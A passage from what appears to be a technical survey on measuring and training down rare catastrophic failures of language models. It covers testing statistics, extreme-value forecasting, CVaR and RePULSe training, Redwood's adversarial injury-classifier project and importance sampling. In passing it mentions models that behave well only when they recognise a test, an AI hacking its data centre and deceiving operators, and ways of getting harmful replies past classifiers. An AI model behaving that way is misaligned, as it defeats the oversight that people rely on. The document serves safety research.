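The relative error depends only on $np$, the expected number of failures. Reducing it to 10 per cent takes about 100 failures, and halving it takes four times as many trials. The costs below are based on one cent per trial to run the model and the detector together.

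| Failure rate | Clean trials to support the claim | Cost | Trials to measure it within 10 per cent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 3,000 | \$30 | 100,000 | \$1,000 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 3 million | \$30,000 | 100 million | \$1 million |
| $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | \$30 million | 100 billion | \$1 billion |
| $3 \times 10^{-14}$ | 100 trillion | \$1 trillion | 3,300 trillion | \$33 trillion |

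Even a large sample can give an imprecise estimate. Angell and colleagues used 10,000 replies per request as the reference for their estimates. If ten of the replies to a request are harmful, the measured rate is $10^{-3}$, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about $4.8 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.8 \times 10^{-3}$.

### The argument from software engineering

Software engineers faced the same problem when computers took over the control of aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, for it to fail. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but such systems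 were so expensive that engineers could rarely test more than ten copies.

Engineers can also fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, but each further improvement takes proportionally more testing. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units between its 40th and 130th failures. Over the same period, the total testing time rose from 22 to 70 times that estimate. Engineers find and remove the frequent faults early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

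One program's failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that only another long run without failures can rule this out. Retraining a language model raises the same problem because it can change the model's replies to any input, so strictly, trials from before the retraining no longer support the bound.

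A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$ and there is no other evidence about it, the expected probability of success next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten safe models, the expected probability that the eleventh is safe is 92 per cent.

Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards gets around the limit only if the safeguards fail independently. If a model fails once in 1,000 queries and a monitor independently misses one failure in 1,000, the combined failure rate is $10^{-6}$. When engineers combined programs written by separate teams, the combination was more reliable than a single program but much less reliable than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. Testing whether two safeguards are independent at very low failure rates would take about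 as many trials as testing the combined system directly.

The argument is weaker for language models in one respect, because developers can test them at any time and run many copies at once. An aircraft controller gets ten or more inputs a second, so an hourly failure rate covers tens of thousands of inputs and requires an extremely low failure rate per input. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that testing can show very low failure rates for a slow system if engineers can test it much faster than it runs in use. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. For language models, three million trials are practical for many developers, and three billion may be practical for a few.

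In their follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected the idea that they had set a fixed numerical limit, such as $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$, on what testing can show. Cheaper computing had made much longer tests possible. But with more trials, the main doubt shifts to the test equipment and the *oracle*, the component that judges whether each output is correct. For language models, the oracle is the catastrophe detector. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the detector cannot recognise the failure at all, no number of clean trials can rule this out, because a detector with that flaw would give a clean result whatever the model did.

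### Dependent trials, new inputs and adversaries

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but test queries often resemble one another. Suppose a developer writes 3,000 prompts, samples 1,000 replies to each, and sees no failures in the three million replies. If some prompts always cause failures and the others never do, the test amounts to only 3,000 trials, and the upper bound on the share of bad prompts is one in 1,000 rather than one in a million. Repeating a prompt at temperature 0 also adds no information, because the reply doesn't change.

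In less extreme cases, with $m$ replies per prompt and a correlation $\rho$ between the results for the same prompt, the effective number of trials is roughly

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the three million trials equivalent to only about 270,000 independent ones. The correlation is hard to estimate when the test has produced no failures.

The bound also applies only to the distribution that produced the test queries. Wu and Hilton name distribution shift as a reason to care about very small probabilities, and its effect can sometimes be bounded. If no input is more than $K$ times as common in use as in testing, then

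$$p_{\text{use}} \le K\, p_{\text{test}}$$

A model with a failure rate of $10^{-6}$ in testing could therefore fail as often as once in 1,000 queries after a shift with $K = 1{,}000$. If its rate in testing were $10^{-12}$, the same shift could raise it to at most $10^{-9}$. A very low failure rate is useful even when a developer expects only a few million queries, because it leaves a margin for such shifts.

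The margin disappears when users send inputs that were impossible in testing, since $K$ is then infinite. Suppose 0.1 per cent of users' queries come from a new application where the model fails 1 per cent of the time. Those queries alone add $10^{-5}$ to the overall failure rate, even if the model never failed in testing. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test is an extreme case, because the features that identify real use never occur in testing.

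Adversaries deliberately make the inputs a model receives in use differ from those in testing. Once someone posts a phrase that makes the model fail, its frequency in use has little to do with its frequency in testing. Developers who want protection against such users have to search for failures too, as Ziegler and colleagues proposed.

A user may get a failure without a clever prompt by sending the same query many times. If a query has a failure probability $q$, sending it $r$ times produces at least one failure with probability $1-(1-q)^r$. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When the model replied once to each request at temperature 0, it gave harmful replies to 1.6 per cent of them. When it replied 10,000 times to each at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 per cent.

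### False alarms and missed failures

The detector's mistakes can make the bound too low or too high. If the detector catches only a share $s$ of real failures, a test with no detected failures gives an upper bound of $3/(ns)$ instead of $3/n$. For example, three million trials with no detected failures give a bound of $2 \times 10^{-6}$ if the detector catches half of all failures. To use this bound, the developer has to know $s$, and measuring it requires real failures of the kind that the test is meant to find.

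To see how far false alarms can outnumber real failures, suppose the true failure rate is $10^{-6}$, and the detector catches every failure but also flags 0.1 per cent of harmless replies. Among a billion replies, it flags 1,000 real failures and about a million harmless replies, so only about one flag in a thousand is genuine. In general, with a false-alarm rate $f$, the share of genuine flags is

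$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

In this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million for half of the flags to be genuine.

A test of three million replies would produce about 3,000 false alarms and three real failures. People could read all of these, so a mediocre detector can still be useful before release if a more reliable judge checks the replies it flags. At a billion queries a day, the same detector would produce a million false alarms daily, far too many for most review teams.

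Subtracting the expected false alarms is much less efficient than checking them. The number of false alarms varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{fn}$. The number of flags from real failures, $pn$, exceeds twice that standard deviation only when $n$ reaches about four billion. Even then, the developer would need to know the false-alarm rate to well within one part in a thousand.

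### Forecasting from the riskiest test queries

A yes-or-no result for each query discards information about how likely that query is to fail. Two queries can both produce refusals in testing even though one has a failure probability of $10^{-4}$ and the other $10^{-12}$. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these differences to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test.

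They measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour, which is the failure rate $q(x)$ on a single fixed input. They then looked at how the highest values grow with the number of queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. The riskiest of $n$ queries should have a value near $Q(n)$. Forecasting a deployment of 100,000 queries from a test of 1,000 requires estimating $Q(100{,}000)$, which is usually higher than every value in the test.

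The method relies on *extreme value theory*, the statistics of unusually large values. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard forms, whatever the shape of the rest. Jones and colleagues assume that a transformed version of the elicitation probability has a *Gumbel* tail, which means that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given value falls linearly as that value increases. The fit has five steps.

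1. Measure $q(x)$ for each of $m$ test queries and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln q)$. Higher elicitation probabilities give higher scores.
2. Keep the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, they cover the range from the top 1 per cent to the top 0.1 per cent.
3. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries with a score above $\psi$. Fit the line $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$ by least squares. The slope $a$ is negative.
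4. For a deployment of $n$ queries, set $S = 1/n$ and solve for the score, $\psi_n = -(\ln n + b)/a$. (The paper prints this formula with the wrong sign before $b$.)
5. Convert the score back into a probability, $Q(n) = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$, which always lies between 0 and 1.

Combining the last two steps gives

$$-\ln Q(n) = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}$$

This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\ln Q(n)$ by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1 per cent begins at $10^{-8}$ and the top 0.1 per cent at $10^{-6}$. The size of the exponent falls from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast applies that factor again for each further tenfold increase in $n$.

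| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-8}$ (from the test) |
| 1,000 | $10^{-6}$ (from the test) |
| 10,000 | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 100,000 | $4.2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 1 million | 0.003 |
| 1 billion | 0.09 |

The researchers calculated three kinds of risk from $Q(n)$. *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries. *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries above a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. *Aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one failure when the model writes one reply to each query:

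$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-q(x_i)\bigr)$$

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is very risky. If each of 500,000 queries has an elicitation probability of $10^{-5}$, the probability that at least one elicits a catastrophic output is 99.3 per cent.

For the main experiments, another model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and their base versions. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. They compared their forecasts with those of a simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

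Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for the simpler method. They came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives a higher figure, 86 per cent, for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

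Forecasts of the other two risks were closer. For behaviour frequency, the average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4 for the simpler method. For aggregate risk in deployments of up to 500,000 queries, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude with a test of 1,000 queries. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the Gumbel method underestimated the worst-query risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method.

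Checking for one fixed sentence misses replies that give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers therefore sampled 100 to 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a key word. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the behaviour was less rare, because a few hundred replies are too few to measure very small probabilities. A reply containing the key word may also lack usable instructions.

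The method also worked on less hostile inputs. The researchers varied the instructions that set up Claude 3.5 Sonnet as, for example, a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A developer most needs a forecast when no instructions in the test have pushed that probability above 0.5. In those cases, the error rose to 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

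None of these experiments extrapolated by more than about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by six orders of magnitude. The fit uses only ten points, and a small error in its slope causes a larger error in the estimate the further it extrapolates. The test queries also have to come from the same distribution as the queries in deployment, and the method doesn't model adversaries who adapt their queries to the model's replies.

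Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, object that the trend may reflect how harmfulness varies among prompts more than how a model's outputs vary in a given scenario. The trend describes a population of queries, so a different mix of prompts can change its slope even if the model stays the same. This objection is weaker for a developer forecasting a particular deployment, because the mix is part of what the developer has to predict. It is stronger when someone treats the slope as a property of the model, or compares two models tested on different sets of prompts.

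The mix of queries can also hide a risk completely. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to an unusual type with an elicitation probability of 0.5. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90 per cent chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the forecast for 100,000 queries in the worked example above would still be $4.2 \times 10^{-4}$, although about ten of those queries would each have an even chance of causing a failure.

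Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful reply, rather than of one fixed sentence, by reweighting samples from a less safe version of the model. They randomly divided the rewordings from their paraphrasing experiment, used 30 per cent to predict the worst-query risk among the rest, and report that the predictions were reliable. But each request had 25 rewordings, so a random division would leave almost every request with versions in both groups. The experiment therefore supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests much more than for new kinds of request.

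## Training on the failures: larger penalties, tail-weighted losses and adversarial examples

An average loss neglects failures because they are rare, so developers can try to make each failure count for more. They can penalize failures more heavily, replace the average with a loss that covers only the worst cases, or use *adversarial training*, in which they search for inputs that make the model fail and train on them.

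### Larger penalties

As before, the prompt is fixed and the reply is one token. If a bad reply has probability $p$ and earns a reward $K$ lower than every other reply, the slope of the average reward with respect to the bad reply's logit has size $p(1-p)K$. For an even choice between two replies whose rewards differ by 1, the slope is 0.25. To get the same slope, the developer needs a penalty $K$ of about 250,000 when $p = 10^{-6}$ and about 250 million when $p = 10^{-9}$.

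The slopes are equal only on average. If the developer subtracts the average reward as a baseline, every episode in the even choice gives a slope estimate of exactly 0.25. With the one-in-a-million reply, nearly every episode gives an estimate close to zero, and about one in a million gives an estimate of 250,000. The standard deviation is 250, a thousand times the average. A larger penalty raises the standard deviation and the average by the same factor, so their ratio stays at about $1/\sqrt{p}$. Estimating the slope to within 10 per cent takes about 100 million episodes, the same number needed to measure the failure rate to that accuracy.

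Common safeguards in training then remove most of this signal. *Gradient clipping* shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, so that one unusual batch cannot ruin the model. In a batch of 1,000 episodes, a single failure with a penalty of 250,000 produces an average slope of 250, which clipping with a limit of 1 reduces to 1. Only one batch in a thousand contains a failure, so the average contribution of failures per batch falls from 0.25 to 0.001. With a limit of $c$ and $B$ episodes per batch, raising the penalty above $cB$ (here 1,000) has no further effect.

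*Reward normalisation* can cancel the penalty completely. In the usual form of GRPO, the developer subtracts the mean reward of a group of replies from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of $G$ replies gets $-K$ and the others get 0, the failure's normalised reward is

$$\frac{-K + K/G}{K\sqrt{G-1}/G} = -\sqrt{G-1}$$

With five replies this is $-2$, whether the penalty is 1 or 250 million. A huge penalty also makes the differences among the other four replies negligible by comparison, so training treats the best and the worst of them almost alike. The Adam optimiser has a similar effect, because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. This division cancels most of the effect of a sudden large gradient and then shrinks the ordinary steps that follow.

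Developers could switch these safeguards off, but a sudden change of 250 in one logit requires large changes to weights that the model uses for every other input. The penalty would also magnify the effect of the detector's mistakes. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless replies, a penalty of 250,000 lowers the average score of harmless replies by 250 points. The difference between a good and a mediocre reply may be only 1 point, so the model would mostly learn to avoid false alarms.

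Where training includes a KL penalty, a much smaller punishment would be enough in the long run. With a KL weight of 1, a reward gap of 14 makes a failure about 1.2 million times less probable, relative to ordinary replies, in the model that maximizes the training objective. Training is slow to reach that model because it samples so few failures. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, also warn that punishing bad replies more heavily in the reward usually lowers average performance.

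### Losses that cover only the worst cases

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure widely used in finance, is the mean loss over the worst fraction $a$ of cases. If $v_a$ is the cutoff that separates the worst fraction $a$ from the rest, then for a loss $\ell$

$$\text{CVaR}_a = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell \mid \ell \ge v_a\right] = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{a}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\ell-\eta,\,0)\right]\right\}$$

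At $a = 1$ this is the ordinary expected loss. The second form is convenient for training because the best value of $\eta$ is the cutoff, so a developer can learn the cutoff and the model's weights together. Only cases beyond the cutoff affect the gradient, and each counts $1/a$ times as much as in an ordinary average. A failure that makes up a share $p$ of the data therefore has weight $p/a$ instead of $p$, as long as $a$ is at least $p$.

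In the earlier example, the loss was 2 on common examples and 10 on one example in a million. If every common example has a loss of exactly 2, the CVaR is 2.008 at $a = 0.001$, 2.8 at $a = 10^{-5}$ and 10 at $a = 10^{-6}$. The developer has to choose a fraction about as small as the failure rate, or common examples will make up most of the tail.

CVaR is hard to estimate for such a small fraction. A batch of $B$ examples contains $aB$ tail examples on average, and once $aB$ is below 1, the batch contains little information about the tail. With 1,000 examples and $a = 10^{-6}$, 99.9 per cent of batches contain no tail examples. The developer can instead use the loss on the worst example in the batch as the estimate, but that example is nearly always an ordinary one. In the example above, these estimates would average 2.008, while the true CVaR is 10.

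*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that batch estimates of such worst-case losses are generally too low on average. For CVaR, the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for a batch of $n$ examples if the losses rise smoothly from the easiest cases to the hardest. A rare catastrophe whose loss is far above all the others breaks that condition.

Training on even fairly mild tails takes many samples. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026), a study of financial hedging, trained trading policies on the worst 0.1 per cent of simulated losses. Only about 50 of 50,000 simulated price paths determine this objective, or about 400 of 400,000. The study compared averaging these losses directly with fitting a curve from extreme value theory to them. The two methods performed about equally well under the general distribution. In a test with more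 extreme losses, the fitted curve gave smaller hedging errors at every sample size. Fitting a curve can therefore make better use of a few extreme cases, but the sample must still contain some.

### Experiments with language models

Two methods apply CVaR to fine-tuning language models. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced one that learns from the model's lowest-scoring replies. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method. Theirs trains a single model to accept $a$ as an input, so users can choose how cautious the model should be. A small extra network predicts the cutoff $\eta$ for each prompt and value of $a$.

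They tested both methods on Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, in three tasks: giving harmless answers, writing positive film reviews and continuing text without toxic language. An automatic scorer rated every reply, and higher scores are better.

| Task | Replies averaged | Earlier method, trained on worst 10% | Earlier method, trained on worst 90% | Adjustable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
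| Harmlessness | Worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 | 8.54 |
| Harmlessness | Worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 | 9.19 |
| Positive reviews | Worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Positive reviews | Worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Low toxicity | Worst 20% | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.105 |
| Low toxicity | Worst 80% | −0.086 | −0.094 | −0.083 |

Training on a narrower tail improved the worst replies in all three tasks. In the harmlessness task, the untrained model scored −2.83 on its worst 20 per cent, so both kinds of training helped a lot. For film reviews, concentrating on the worst 10 per cent lowered the broader average from 0.89 to 0.79, but results varied by about 0.25 between training runs, so this difference is uncertain. The adjustable model roughly matched the better of the two fixed ones each time. Liu, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic scores do not perfectly reflect human judgement.

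All of these tails are too common to represent rare catastrophes. The smallest fraction used in training was the worst one in ten replies, and using the worst one in a million would take about a million replies per prompt to get one tail example. The method also selects the worst replies to each prompt and then averages over prompts, so if the model always fails on one prompt in a million, that prompt still has a weight of one in a million.

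Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training has to make typical replies worse. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, 2026) trained models on comparisons between pairs of replies and replaced the average result with a measure of risk. They report better safety with no statistically significant drop in how often judges preferred the model's replies. They also warn that estimates of most risk measures from small samples are biased, and smaller training steps do not remove the bias. Their algorithm tracks and corrects it, leaving only the random error that affects any training on samples. Zhao and colleagues think average performance usually falls. The harmlessness and film-review scores suggest that whether it falls depends on the task.

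*Worst-group training* avoids the problem of small batches if the developer already knows which cases are rare. The developer divides the data into groups and minimises the largest of their average losses:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

The size of a group no longer matters, and the developer can draw equally often from a group of 100 examples and a group of 100 million. But the developer must first recognise the dangerous group and collect examples of it. If there are only a few examples, a large network may memorise them without learning to handle similar cases. The group with the highest loss may also be harmless text that no model can predict well, such as lists of serial numbers.

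### A second model that writes bad replies

Zhao and colleagues tried to produce more failures to train on. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to write low-scoring replies that the main model might also write. They reweight these replies to approximate the failures the main model would produce. At each step, the main model gets an ordinary reinforcement learning update and another that lowers the probability of the bad replies.

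The extra update avoids the factor $p$. If $P_\theta$ is the total probability of a bad reply to some prompt, then

$$\nabla \ln P_\theta = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid \text{bad})}\left[\nabla \ln p_\theta(y)\right]$$

The right-hand side is an average over bad replies only, so it doesn't become small just because bad replies are rare. A developer who can sample from the model's failures can therefore lower the log-probability of failure without knowing that probability. In the main experiments, the researchers used a softer target that gives more weight to lower-scoring replies. They suspect that a strict cutoff worked worse because it gives the second model no signal when none of its samples falls below the cutoff.

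In a small test, DistilGPT2 completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability that it would produce a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then barely at all, which agrees with the earlier calculations for rare replies. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower value with nearly the same average reward.

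They also trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average reward and bad replies, at least where bad replies were rare, even though it made half as many updates to the main model. Its advantage depended on a fairly strong KL penalty, which let training nearly converge. With weaker penalties, ordinary reinforcement learning with twice as many updates did better. They tested each smaller model on 50,000 replies and each larger one on 10,000, which is too few to measure failure rates near $10^{-6}$.

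### The injury experiment

Adversarial training searches for bad inputs instead of bad outputs. It is especially useful for failures that depend on an unusual input, because the model may fail often once it gets one. In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research used it in what was probably the field's first attempt to make a model very reliable at avoiding a failure that is hard to define formally.

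They chose a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, continued three sentences of fan fiction with one more, and the system failed if that sentence introduced a physical injury to a character. A classifier with 304 million parameters scored each proposed sentence by how likely it was to introduce an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and GPT-Neo generated another.

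The team trained the first version of the classifier on 166,210 passages labelled by contractors, about 10 per cent of them injurious. The team counted passages marked "Unsure" as injurious to make the classifier cautious. Three rounds of attack followed, and after each one the team retrained the classifier with the new examples.

1. Contractors wrote injurious passages by hand and could submit one if the classifier gave it a score below 0.05. This added 1,492 training examples.
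2. GPT-3 paraphrased the successful passages, and the team kept the versions that the classifier accepted. This added 12,514 examples.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This added 4,904 examples.

Other people then labelled the attackers' submissions, because a submission might not contain an injury. In the third round, 62 per cent of the training examples contained an injury.

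For the finished system the team used a much stricter threshold, between 0.0017 and 0.0021 depending on the classifier. They chose the lowest value at which human raters still liked the filtered sentences about as much as unfiltered ones. At that threshold the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, but this did little damage because the generator could write another sentence. The team noted that a strict threshold might not work as well in more open-ended tasks.

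On ordinary data, adversarial training made no measurable difference. In a new set of 100,033 passages, 2,447 were injurious. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these, a failure rate of about one in 50,000 passages. The classifier from the first round of attacks missed three. With two failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 16,000, so the test could not have detected even a fairly large improvement. Measuring a rate of one in 50,000 to within 10 per cent would take about five million labelled passages.

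Attackers did need more time. The table gives the average minutes a contractor spent per successful attack, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |
| Without the tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |

The final classifier also caught many attacks that had fooled the earlier ones. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that most of its remaining failures were old ones that training had not fixed. One researcher rated ten successful attacks on each classifier without knowing which classifier they had fooled, and found those on the final one somewhat less severe.

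### The reassessment

Redwood Research had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced text describing an injury. It wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that it had fallen well short of this goal and that its first announcement had been too positive. Randomly chosen passages still caused failures, and adversarial training had not reduced how often they did.

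Severe failures also remained. Using the rewriting tool, one of the researchers took about 40 minutes to find a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10 per cent chance of being injurious, below even the strict threshold. The contractors had mostly produced borderline cases, such as a remark hinting that someone had been killed the day before. The team blamed its own instructions, which told the contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious.

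A later check showed that the classifier had not really learned the attack examples. With an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it judged more than 99 per cent of held-out tool-assisted passages harmless, although most of them contained injuries. The team thought the model was too small to learn much from about 6,000 examples. They also suspected that attacks took longer largely because the classifier had learned to recognise their style. If so, an attacker with a different style would have needed less time, and the classifier would hardly have improved on ordinary passages.

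Redwood Research proposed training on the most severe failures and updating the model much more often. The team had updated it only once during the final round, so contractors could reuse the same simple tricks, and more frequent updates might have forced them to find new ones. The team also wanted a task in which failure requires skill. Their classifier could fail just by misunderstanding a story, whereas the catastrophes they feared, such as an AI system hacking its own data centre and deceiving its operators, require great competence. A capable model should easily avoid such catastrophes if training gives it the right incentives.

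The researchers didn't see the project as evidence that adversarial training cannot work, because their own mistakes could explain the result. It is better evidence that attacks can take twice as long while the failure rate on ordinary inputs stays the same, so developers need to measure both.

Zhao and colleagues later found signs that training on bad outputs also protects against bad inputs. An automated attack on ten prompts succeeded less often against their models than against ordinarily trained ones. They see training on bad outputs and searching for bad inputs as complementary, since a second model can write more bad replies to prompts that attackers have found. Angell and colleagues found large differences between rewordings of the same request, which is a reason not to expect too much from any fixed set of attacks.

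### Finding the first failure

Searching for failures can be far more efficient than random sampling. At the injury system's failure rate, people would have to label about 50,000 random passages to find one failure, while a contractor with the tool needed less than half an hour. But all of these remedies need failures to train on. A large penalty has no direct effect on a reply that the model never writes in training, and CVaR cannot give extra weight to a case missing from every batch. Even RePULSe has this limit. Zhao and colleagues expect that the second model may have little to learn from if the first model writes very few bad replies at the start.

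The Alignment Research Center points out that as catastrophic inputs become rarer, finding even one for adversarial training can take more computation than the red team has, while attackers may later search with more resources than the developer had. A search that finds nothing gives the developer no example to train on, so the center looks for ways to estimate the probability of catastrophic outputs without finding an input that causes one.

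## Estimating by searching for inputs: importance sampling

A search for failures shows that a model can fail, but not how often it does, because the search favours bad prompts. If the developer knows exactly how strongly the search favoured each input, they can correct for this using *importance sampling*. They draw inputs from a *proposal distribution*, a substitute that makes the target event common, and reweight each input to estimate the event's probability under the original distribution.

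### The reweighting identity

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ under the input distribution $\mathcal{D}$, let $q(x)$ be its probability under the proposal, and let $P$ be the probability of the target event. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ gives

$$P = \sum_x p(x)\,C(M(x)) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,C(M(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[w(x)\,C(M(x))\right]$$

where $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$ is the *weight* of the input. The developer draws $n$ inputs from $q$, adds up the weights of those that cause the event, and divides by $n$. If the proposal makes an input a thousand times too common, that input counts as a thousandth of a hit.

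The identity holds for any proposal that gives some probability to every input that can cause the event. The estimate is then *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions is exactly $P$. The choice of proposal affects only the variance, which *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) states for language models in a form equivalent to

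$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat P) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[w(x)^2\,C(M(x))\right] - P^2\right)$$

The best proposal is the original distribution restricted to inputs that cause the event. Every draw then causes the event and has weight exactly $P$, so a single sample gives the right answer. Owen's lecture slides *Monte Carlo* (2018) describe this proposal as perfect but unattainable, because computing its weights requires knowing $P$.

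A good proposal can be far from perfect and still save a great deal of work. Suppose $P = 10^{-6}$ and the proposal causes the event in 10 per cent of draws, each with a weight of $10^{-5}$. The average is $0.1 \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-6}$, as it should be. The variance of a single draw is

$$0.1 \times (10^{-5})^2 - (10^{-6})^2 = 9 \times 10^{-12}$$

so its standard deviation is $3 \times 10^{-6}$, three times $P$. With $n$ draws the relative error is $3/\sqrt{n}$, which reaches 10 per cent at 900 draws. Naive sampling needs about 100 million. Both methods see roughly 100 hits (90 in one case, 100 in the other), but importance sampling gets them about 100,000 times faster.

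Equal weights make this example unusually favourable. When weights differ, a few heavy draws can dominate the sum. A common check is the *effective sample size*,

$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which equals $n$ when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when one draw has nearly all the weight. Owen illustrates the problem with a software project of ten tasks that takes about 18 days on average. He wanted the probability that it takes more than 70. His first proposal made every task four times longer on average, and 10,000 draws had an effective sample size of only 4.9, with 43 per cent of the weight on a single draw. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 draws he got $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ with a standard error of about 1 per cent, and a variance about 1,200 times lower than naive sampling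 would have given. Lengthening the other tasks had mostly made the weights uneven. Changing words in a prompt that have no effect on the model's output would do the same.

### When the proposal misses part of the event

A more dangerous error cannot be detected from the sampled weights. Suppose the event in the worked example can happen in two ways, each with probability $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The proposal produces the first way in 10 per cent of draws, with a weight of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, and the second in one draw in a billion, with a weight of 500.

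After 900 draws, the developer has almost certainly seen only the first way. The estimate is then about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, half the true value, with an apparent relative error of 10 per cent. The effective sample size among the hits also looks perfect, because every hit has the same weight. But the true standard error, calculated from the variance formula, is more than 500 times $P$. Nearly all of it comes from the one run in about a million that includes a draw of the second kind, which by itself raises the estimate to 0.56. The estimator is unbiased only because these rare, huge overestimates balance the many runs that are too low.

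Unbiased estimates that cannot be negative always have this asymmetry. At most one run in ten can give an estimate ten or more times the true probability, since otherwise the average would be too high. Underestimates have no such limit, and nearly every run can return zero. A developer trying to rule out a catastrophe needs the opposite, a limit on how often the estimate is far too low.

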